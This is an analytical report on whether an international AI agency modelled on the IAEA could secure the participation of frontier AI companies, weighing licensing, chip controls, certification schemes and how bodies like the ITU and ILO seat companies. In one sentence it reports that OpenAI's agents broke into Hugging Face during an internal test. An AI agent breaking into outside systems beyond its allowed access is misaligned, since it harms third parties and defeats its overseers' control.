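# Could an IAEA-style agency for AI win the participation of private AI companies?

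## What an IAEA-style agency would ask of AI companies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its members are states. Since 2023, politicians, scholars and the heads of some AI companies have proposed a similar agency for artificial intelligence, usually called "an IAEA for AI".

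The comparison is awkward because states would join the new agency and vote in it, but a small number of private companies build the technology. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, an essay on international law and the technology industry, points out that by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. The firms that matter most here are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An agency of states would depend on what these firms do, but some of the largest technology companies stayed away from UNESCO's 2025 forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. Could such an agency get the frontier companies to take part, and what would taking part mean?

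### What the agency would do

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that states set up by treaty and in which they hold the votes. The Statute of the IAEA requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its help does not further any military purpose. The agency checks this through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. If a state receiving help breaks the terms and does not fix the breach in reasonable time, the agency can stop the help and take back the material. The British foreign ministry's print of the Statute, FCDO (1958), also requires the agency to notify the UN Security Council of questions within the Council's competence.

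The IAEA deals with states. A state asks for the agency's help, and if there is a breach, the state is held responsible and loses the nuclear material. An AI agency designed the same way would deal with governments, and each government would have to deal with the companies in its own territory.

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have three tasks in mind: setting standards, inspecting, and reporting breaches. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, gave one of the more careful early accounts. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the companies' own people helped to shape the idea from early on. They described an "Advanced AI Governance Organization", with the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization among its precedents, and they separated four functions:

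- setting safety norms and standards for how developers build and release AI;
- helping governments and developers to put those standards into practice;
- monitoring compliance, through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences;
- controlling inputs, which means managing or monitoring models, computing power and data.

An agency's standards would require a company to test its models and assess their risks in a prescribed way. Monitoring would bring outsiders into its offices and systems, and licensing would give them a say in whether it may go ahead. Control of inputs would let outsiders know how many chips the company runs and perhaps what it runs on them. Ho and colleagues were firm that safe development called for international standards, but they answered only "maybe" on monitoring and control of inputs, the demands that would weigh most on a company.

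Reporting has since become more prominent. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that the speech came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. A reporting duty would require a company to tell others about such incidents quickly, even embarrassing ones.

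AI differs from the nuclear case in two ways that bear directly on the companies. First, inspectors can walk around an enrichment plant or an aircraft, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) observes that companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. An AI inspector would therefore need a good deal of help from the company under inspection. Second, the agency would have different benefits to offer in return. The IAEA can give a country nuclear assistance and can withdraw it. Ho and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that access to advanced AI could draw participants into an international regime in a similar way, and they list incentives to participate among the main challenges for their organisation. Access is a weak inducement for firms that make frontier models, though it might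 well attract a country that has none.

### How the proposal developed

Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, outlined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?* The idea reached a wider public after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI that large technology companies would help support and guide.

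A month later the proposal came from a company, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The post, by Altman and two fellow founders, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers could deploy them, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would help make this workable. The founders argued that models below the threshold should be exempt from licences and audits, and that the agency should concentrate on existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

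Under the post's plan, companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries would then put the requirements into effect, and the international authority would come at some later point. OpenAI was therefore endorsing strong powers for a body that did not exist, and offering voluntary steps in the meantime.

In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and added that only member states could create one. Others used similar words for quite different bodies. According to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had in mind something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. A joint research centre would ask companies for researchers and computing power, and would have no reason to inspect them. The literature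 review *International AI Institutions* found 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models, only one of which is enforcing standards or restrictions. It also warned that such proposals may underestimate how much states now prefer extending old institutions to founding new ones.

The warning proved correct when the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, an agreement on digital cooperation that doesn't mention an agency for AI. It provides for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which needs inspectors to serve its purpose. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice.

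Altman continued to invoke the IAEA after the Compact. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* reports that at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". "Coordination" suggests something milder than the inspections and restrictions proposed in 2023. In July he proposed a forum under American leadership that would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that follow the rules. He named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also favours international oversight but, as SiliconANGLE notes, has argued for something more prescriptive, closer to the Federal Aviation Administration,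 the American air safety regulator.

In September Altman again proposed verification, telling the Security Council that common standards should let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, as Stanciuc reports. Guterres went further in November, asking governments at a summit in Barbados to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that the companies themselves must be held accountable, but he left open how an organisation of states would do that.

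### Four degrees of buy-in

A company can take part in an IAEA-style agency in some ways and refuse others, so this report divides participation, or "buy-in," into four increasing degrees instead of asking only whether a company would join. The table applies each degree to a company that is about to release a new model.

| Degree of buy-in | What the company does | What this means for the release |
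|---|---|---|
| Attending | Takes part in meetings about the rules | It sends a delegate to the meeting where governments discuss models of this kind |
| Pledging | Makes a public promise about its conduct | It signs a pledge to test the model for dangerous abilities |
| Giving access | Lets inspectors examine its systems | It hands the model to outside testers before the release |
| Accepting decisions | Complies with rulings that bind it | It delays the release when the agency tells it to |

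The requests become much more burdensome from top to bottom. Sending a delegate requires only travel expenses. A pledge demands little of a company until somebody checks it. Giving access exposes trade secrets and may reveal faults that the company would rather find itself. Delaying a release can cost a great deal of money, particularly if a competitor releases its own model in the meantime.

Frontier AI companies have done something at each of these levels, though seldom with an international body. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the chief AI officer of Meta attended the Delhi summit, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI has pledged to work with other leading developers on a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support". This is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. The plan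 containing this pledge also supports global standards for deciding when development should slow or stop, but supporting such standards falls short of agreeing to be bound by them.

On access, OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* supports a role for CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in evaluating frontier systems and testing their safeguards. OpenAI wants the review to be clear and predictable and to lead to timely deployment. This is real support for outside testing, but by an office of OpenAI's own government and on terms that suit the company's release schedule.

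The clearest case of a binding decision also comes from a national government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. The case shows that a frontier company will withdraw a finished product when a government with legal power over it orders it to. It is much weaker evidence of how the company would respond to an international agency without that power.

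At the Security Council in September, Altman and Amodei both said that their companies would slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also reports that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier". These releases did not necessarily break the promise, because each company had left itself to judge whether a threat existed. An agency with the powers that OpenAI described in 2023 would take over part of that judgement, so a company could sincerely pledge to slow down and still resist an agency whose decisions were binding.

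### Three views, and what divides them

People hold roughly three views on whether an agency could secure the companies' participation. Some think governments can bind the companies without their consent, since the agency would make rules for states, which make law for firms. Others think the companies need a formal place in the agency, because they hold the knowledge, the computing power and the models that it would have to examine. A third group, including Nabil, thinks a single central agency is the wrong design for a technology with so many uses and developers, and that existing bodies should do the work instead.

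The disagreement is partly about what the companies' past conduct predicts. Summits and voluntary commitments are early steps toward an agency if companies that attend and pledge tend to let inspectors in later. But if companies attend and pledge because it demands little of them, or because it holds off stricter rules, the same record is evidence against their accepting inspections. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, seem to have had this second possibility in mind. According to SiliconANGLE, they argued that the G7 group of rich democracies should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

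People also disagree about whether international rules can be applied to private companies through states. Nabil argues that a handful of states dominate the nuclear sector while private firms matter far more in AI, so an agency designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants would suit AI poorly. But private firms run nuclear plants in some countries, and they also run airlines and build aircraft. If international rules apply to those firms through national law, Nabil's objection is much weaker.

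That leaves the home governments, whose law governs each company where it is based and does most of its work. The day before Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reports. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a slightly softer American policy, in which Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures of global governance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American and DeepSeek is Chinese, so nearly every country in the world could join an agency while the home governments of all four companies stayed out.

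## The view that governments can bind companies without their consent

A company that skips a UN meeting is still subject to the law of every country where it operates or sells. On the first of the three views, this legal authority is most of what an AI agency needs. Its member governments would have long experience of making reluctant firms comply by refusing licences, imposing fines, closing markets and cutting off supplies. They regulate banks, for example, without needing the banks' consent. It would therefore matter little which companies attended meetings in Bangkok or New Delhi.

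The AI industry's concentration supports this argument. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that it happens in a few large, visible places. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks that international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. He adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three firms, whereas each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

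Companies may also want common rules once some rules look inevitable. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that one set of requirements is cheaper to meet than many, and that firms under strict rules want their rivals to face the same ones. A disaster at one company could also turn the public against all of them, as reactor accidents turned people against nuclear power.

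There is some direct evidence that governments can bind companies without their consent. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under American restrictions. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Baidu had to wait roughly six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Neither government needed the company's agreement, but each acted alone on a company within its jurisdiction. An international agency would have to get many governments to support one standard.

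### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to do this through what they call jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would certify each country's regulation of AI, not each company, and members would restrict trade with uncertified countries. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, so industry also helped design the proposal.

First, a group of willing states would found the organisation and work out minimum standards with national regulators. These would cover risks that states broadly agree on, above all threats to public safety. Each country could go further on matters such as privacy, where values differ.

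The organisation then checks whether each country has written the standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues model this on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering that reviews a country's laws and also assesses whether its system achieves eleven practical outcomes.

Members enforce the verdict through trade. They allow imports of AI products only if the entire supply chain is in certified countries, so a firm in a certified country could not sell them software that contains an uncertified country's model. They can also refuse to export key inputs, especially advanced chips, to uncertified countries.

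An optional last step makes these trade bars a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort that every government would rather leave to others. If each member must have the bars in its own law to keep its certificate, punishment happens by default, and the political effort falls on whoever wants to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if a key market left and others dropped their bars in response.

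A company would meet all of this as domestic law. In one version that Trager and colleagues sketch, countries would have to require three licences:

- **For a model.** Above a certain amount of computation, for example 10^24 arithmetic operations, the company tells its regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware. The company or a third party assesses the risks, and the regulator controls access to the finished model.
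- **For the company.** A firm that trains models on this scale must show that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.
- **For the data centre.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips may not supply computing power to unlicensed companies or projects, and it must report customers who train frontier models.

The data centre licence makes the other two hard to evade, because an unlicensed company would struggle to find a machine to train on. The example threshold is low by current standards. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that amount. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the threshold over time.

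International inspectors have only a small part in this plan. A country without the means to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do it, but would impose any penalties itself. Countries with frontier companies would probably use their own agencies, which would also keep technical secrets from foreign officials. OpenAI or Google might therefore never meet an international inspector. Of the four degrees of buy-in, the scheme tries to secure access and obedience to binding decisions, but for a national regulator.

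Trager and colleagues support the design with precedents from other industries, including aviation. The International Maritime Organization audits countries and has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, although Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. These cases are fair evidence that the threat of exclusion influences governments and, through them, private shipowners and banks. They are weaker evidence for AI, because a model, unlike a ship, never has to enter a port where it could be detained.

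Trade law seems to leave room for trade bars based on international AI standards. World Trade Organization agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided the measure is not disguised protectionism. A panel hearing a complaint would weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that bars based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively, though they acknowledge some doubt about whether existing trade law covers AI.

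### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his proposal more on chips than on finished products. He describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades, each of which would take another decision away from companies.

The first is domestic regulation of any training run above a threshold, which he puts at 10^26 operations. Initially a company would only have to notify its government. Later it might have to submit a case that the run is acceptably safe and wait for approval. It would also have to strengthen its security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of the RAND research institute's five security levels, the level needed to stop organised cybercriminals.

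Auditors would check for secret training runs, perhaps by sending coded challenges to random chips. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about the work. Before a model's release, the regulator could demand more tests, further training or stronger protections. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to acquire large numbers of advanced chips.

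Belfield's second institution is an International AI Agency, his "IAEA for AI", which would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. It would focus on projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters, whereas Trager's organisation would focus on countries, though Belfield calls the difference a matter of degree. Companies would get one set of tests instead of a dozen. In return, the agency would first check whether they followed their published safety policies, then try remote monitoring, and much later perhaps send auditors into data centres. Belfield would limit such visits to the largest clusters, where auditors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

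Belfield also notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, because they feared for their trade secrets. This counts against the view that companies' consent does not matter, since a company with no vote in an agency can still pressure a government that has one.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards. A company in such a country could not rely on a stockpile for long, since each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. Members could begin tracking chips using reports from only six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Later chips might include hardware that confirms their location,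 or that disables them unless an outside party keeps renewing permission. A company whose chips required this permission would depend on it whether or not the company supported the agency.

The fourth is a public-private partnership, led by the United States with its allies, that would train frontier models itself. Companies would join as partners and contractors. The newest chips would go first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it, so companies outside it could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's, but could not compete at the frontier. This institution would change the companies' business more than the others would, and it also most needs their consent. Belfield does not think a government could impose it, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. Washington would therefore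 want their "active and willing partnership".

The plan has two other limits. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, and that would leave DeepSeek outside. He also assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. If algorithms improved enough that they didn't, controlling chips would be much less effective.

### When a company would join

Both schemes assume that exclusion can substitute for consent. In a simple illustrative model, a company decides whether to join, which means accepting the rules and supporting its home government's membership. If it joins and its rivals do too, it gains g, perhaps from common rules and greater public trust. If it joins and they do not, it loses l, because it bears costs and delays that they avoid. If it stays out, it loses m because some markets are closed to it.

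Let p be the chance that the rivals join. On average, joining is worth pg − (1 − p)l and staying out is worth −m. The company therefore does better by joining when

p > (l − m) / (g + l)

In the table, g is 10 and l is 30. In the last column, the company is assumed to think its rivals have a 50% chance of joining.

| Cost of staying out (m) | Chance of rivals joining that p must exceed | Choice at an even chance |
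|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | Stays out |
| 20 | 0.25 | Joins |
| 40 | None: it joins whatever rivals do | Joins |

With no closed markets, the company must be more than 75 per cent confident that its rivals will join before it joins too. If the closed markets are worth 20, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. If they are worth more than 30, the company is better off joining whatever its rivals do.

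A company may join a regime even if it would prefer that nobody had founded it. In the middle row, joining at an even chance brings an average loss of 10, while staying out brings a certain loss of 20.

The calculation also suggests that meetings matter if m is below 30. Companies that expect their rivals to stay out will then stay out too, so the expectation can fulfil itself. Attending and pledging might help by making each company more confident that the others will join. Governments can safely ignore who attends only when exclusion is very costly.

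The model leaves out a good deal, including how m depends on which countries join. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the organisation and draw in others through trade. That works only if the first members buy enough AI, or control enough of the chip supply, for exclusion to hurt. If the United States stayed out, as its present opposition suggests it would, an American company would keep its home market. Closing their markets would also hurt members, whose own businesses would lose access to the excluded models, so companies might reasonably doubt that members would do it.

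The model also gives the company only two choices, whereas a real company could lobby to weaken the rules, or sell a certified AI model in member countries and a different one at home. But the pressure to join would be stronger than in the model in one respect, because import bars would also hit the rivals that stayed out, so a company that joined alone would lose less to them. If l fell from 30 to 20 while m was 20, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to zero.

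### Moving abroad, or selling from outside

Companies might avoid a government's rules by moving abroad. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which AI development shifts to countries with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The same article cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who say this may never leave, and a company that opposes a rule has a reason to warn that it will drive companies away.

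Companies would gain less by moving under these schemes than under ordinary national regulation. A company that moved to an uncertified country would lose access to members' markets. Belfield's chip agreement would also cut off chip supplies to any country that set itself up as a "compute haven", his term for the AI equivalent of a tax haven. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some see provisions of the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the law by relocating themselves or their systems.

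A government may also keep its power over a company that moves abroad. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China then ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, and in August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China was blocking a sale rather than enforcing safety standards, and Manus is not a frontier AI company, but moving its headquarters did not free it from Beijing's authority, even when one of the world's richest technology companies owned it.

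Regulation is also probably not the main reason companies choose one country over another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap with the United States much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than to its digital laws. But her evidence comes from privacy and competition rules, and a regulator that could stop a training run might give a company a stronger reason to leave.

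Online sales from abroad are harder to prevent. Customs officers can stop a machine at the border, but a user can reach a foreign model through a website. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

Large companies are still exposed to member countries' laws because they want paying customers, and a bank or hospital in a member country is unlikely to build its services on a model that the country's law forbids. Similarly, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the European Union's privacy rules to keep their access to the European market, as Trager and colleagues point out.

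The reply fails for models that anyone can download for free. Governments have no sale to forbid, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that about two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023, the large general-purpose models on which other products build, were open source. Chip controls could still limit who trains the next such model, but they would not affect copies already in circulation.

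Companies can also get around chip controls. Chinese firms responded to American restrictions by stockpiling chips, renting computing power through the cloud and speeding up their own research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says DeepSeek used restricted chips to train a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though its full development costs were probably much higher. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that China was years away from making equivalent chips. The two accounts are compatible if controls slow a country down without stopping it. DeepSeek was matching an existing model, which is easier than leading, so a compute haven might follow the frontier without overtaking it.

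Relocation and online sales therefore weaken the view but do not defeat it if the large markets act together, which is hard to achieve. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments must trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules, and that this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs. He also expects countries' competing interests to get in the way and push them towards isolation. A club could still bind a company that needed its markets or chips, but two rival clubs would give companies somewhere else to go.

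### Governments depend on the companies' knowledge

A government may have full legal power over a company and still not know what to order it to do. Trager and colleagues accept that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write standards, and that any new body would have to draw on that expertise.

This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the risk grows where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI has all three features. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how capture could happen in American AI policy, and describe the industry's influence over that debate as already extensive. A captured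 agency could bind every frontier company to rules that the companies had largely written.

Defenders of the view can answer that officials learn from running a licensing regime, because it obliges companies to hand over details of their training runs and lets regulators arrange independent tests. Smaller countries could share the international organisation's experts, which would cost less than hiring their own. Some useful tests also need little inside knowledge. An evaluator can check whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack without knowing how the company trained it, and Trager and colleagues note that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had run related tests on OpenAI and Anthropic systems by 2023.

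Another answer is to create a market for expertise. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and industry standards leave public choices in private hands. The proposal is meant to address both problems. The private regulators could specialise and pay for scarce talent. But their income would come from the firms they oversee, so the government would need enough expertise to notice when a regulator was too lenient and revoke its licence.

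None of these answers fully deals with knowledge that only a company has. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A model that once needed 10^25 operations would now need 10^24, and could fall below a threshold meant to cover it. The company would know first, and telling an international regulator could reveal the discovery to competitors and hostile governments. Trager and colleagues suggest that it might be enough for the home regulator to know until the method spreads. But that regulator would still depend on the company to tell it that the rule no longer worked.

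## The view that companies need a formal place in the agency

People who want companies inside the agency start from the agency's dependence on them. An agency is in a weak position if it has to ask a company whether its rules still work. They think an agency of states alone would fail because private companies hold the knowledge, the models and the computing power.

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test. The company that ran the test has the logs, and its engineers may be the only people who can explain them. If only states belonged to the agency, the information would go first to the company's home government, which would decide what to pass on. It might hold some back, because a flaw in its leading company's model could also affect its own banks and army. If the company were a member, its engineers could talk directly to the agency's engineers. The agency would also need the companies'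 help with standards, because government delegates can write a test for dangerous abilities but can't find out whether it works on the newest models unless the companies let someone try it.

Governments could hire their own experts, but they would start far behind the companies. Chesterman notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Industry's models that year were on average 29 times larger than universities'. About 70 per cent of people with a new doctorate in AI now go into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades ago. Most of these figures predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the gap is probably wider today.

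### Power without a seat

Chesterman thinks the divide between the public and private sectors may matter more for AI than the divides between America and China or between rich and poor countries. He says economic power, and increasingly political power, is moving from governments to companies. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. When they have turned to existing laws, such as antitrust, the companies' lawyers have outmatched theirs.

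Chesterman compares the technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. The comparison also weakens his argument, since the British government took over that company's territories and army in 1858. He notes that China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. Governments can evidently still overpower a large company if they accept such losses, though he doubts that the United States or the European Union would.

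He also argues that international organisations are often ill-suited to the direct participation of companies and often "vehemently opposed" to it. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, called on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" not to use AI systems that put human rights at undue risk, but it only encouraged the private sector to obey the laws that already applied to it.

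If Chesterman is right on both points, the usual rules of such bodies exclude the companies that could make an AI agency work. But Chesterman also describes a "tragedy of AI governance", in which users have an interest in limits on AI but no leverage, while companies have leverage but no interest in limits that would reduce their profits. A seat would give companies more leverage, but it would help only if it also gave them a reason to accept limits.

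A member company would learn early which standards were coming and could argue against unworkable ones. Following an international standard can also help a company sell its products. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, said in Geneva in July 2026 that linked standards bring credibility and access to markets, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). And a company might commit more readily if it could watch its rivals do the same. These benefits could plausibly bring a company to meetings and win its support for a testing standard, but they seem too small to make it delay a valuable release.

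### Chesterman and Hall's proposal

Chesterman made a more practical proposal in July 2026 with Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist. Both had been involved in the UN's advisory body on AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call AI governance "primarily a public-private problem", because all states, whatever their alliances, are struggling with technology that private firms developed under little public oversight. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would

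- maintain a global base of evidence;
- support common standards for safety testing, model evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring;
- help governments to build the capacity to regulate;
- provide a trusted forum for sharing information about frontier risks.

The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would not be a world government for AI or license every model. That wording leaves room to license a few especially dangerous models, though they don't propose it. They also give the agency no inspectors and no power to stop a release, which makes it much weaker than the authority OpenAI's founders described in 2023. The agency would need companies to attend, share what they know and probably submit models for evaluation, but it would rarely need them to follow orders. This makes their participation easier to win, but also less valuable.

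Chesterman and Hall argue that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" could begin the work without waiting for a universal treaty. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could build momentum. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but should not be able to delay the start. The coalition could build on an existing network of national AI institutes, which is already developing shared evaluation methods.

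Companies would be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it". Chesterman and Hall do not settle whether companies would vote, or who would decide which of them were responsible. If the founding states picked companies they trusted, the most reckless developer, whose models the agency would most need to see, would stay outside. If companies instead had to qualify, for instance by handing over their models for testing, the membership requirement would give the agency some access, but fewer companies would apply.

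### How three organisations seat companies

Some international bodies already give companies a formal place, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the UN's agency for digital technologies; the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards; and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names.

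| | ITU | ILO | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | States, with minor exceptions | Governments (half the votes), employers (a quarter) and workers (a quarter) | Directors whom company, technical and user groups help to choose; governments advise |
| Who pays | Mainly states; company members pay about 9% | States | Mainly domain-name companies, through fees |
| Who can block | States, by vote; a home government can also refuse a company's application | Employers, but only with allies | Domain-name companies, on domain-name policy, if they vote together |
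| What a frontier company would get | A say on technical standards but none on treaties | A share in its country's one employer vote | Votes, and a contract that it could lose |

Companies join the ITU as "Sector Members". The ITU's constitution lets them take a full part in the work of their sector, such as standardisation, and chair its meetings. Specialists do much of the drafting in study groups, where a company's engineers can submit proposals and argue for them. But the ITU's *Recognition of the rights and obligations of all Sector Members* (2006) confirms that, with two exceptions, only states vote, including on the approval of standards.

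Companies have much less say when states negotiate treaties. ITU's *Participation* lists them as observers at those conferences, with no right to submit proposals or join the debate. Yet the binding rules are in the treaties, and states must impose them on the telecommunications operators they authorise. An AI agency on this pattern would let OpenAI help write a test for dangerous abilities, but would not let it join the debate when governments decided whether failing the test should stop a release.

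A company can do a little to obstruct a standard. In the last round of comments on a draft, the ITU lets a Sector Member object and propose changes, as a state can, which may at least cause delay. But standards with policy or regulatory implications, which would include many AI safety standards, go through a separate procedure. Home governments have more power to block companies. ITU's *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management* explains that a company's application goes to its national administration for approval, so Washington could keep OpenAI out and Beijing could keep out DeepSeek.

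The price would deter neither of them, because a Sector Member in standardisation pays the ITU 31,800 Swiss francs a year. ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) projects revenue of 165.5 million francs in 2026, including 113.2 million from states and 14.1 million from all Sector Members.

Companies may not take a seat in the agency even if it costs them little. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, and a Chinese state-backed academy now leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Stokel-Walker reports that Taddei said his friends in China had planned and organised themselves. American companies have an obvious reason to attend if Chinese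 institutions are drafting the tests, but by Taddei's account many of their executives have not noticed.

The ILO gives business a vote. Under its constitution (ILO, 1947), every member state sends four delegates to the conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each votes individually, so an employer can vote against their own government. If a country sends an employer but no worker, the employer can speak but not vote, which discourages governments from favouring one side. The Governing Body has the same balance, with 28 seats for governments and 14 each for employers and workers (ILO, 2015).

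Employers hold a quarter of the votes at the ILO, so they cannot alone block a decision that needs a simple majority, which is the default. Some decisions, such as adding a subject to the next conference's agenda, need two thirds. If all the delegates vote and every employer votes against such a proposal, they can defeat it when slightly more than one in nine of the other delegates also vote against it.

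A frontier company would gain little from this arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would share one American vote with every other employer in the country. Most of the other industry delegates would come from countries with no frontier company. They would represent banks, factories and hospitals that buy AI, and might well want strict safety rules for the companies that supply it. The agency could reserve the industry seats for frontier developers, but a handful of firms would then hold a quarter of the votes.

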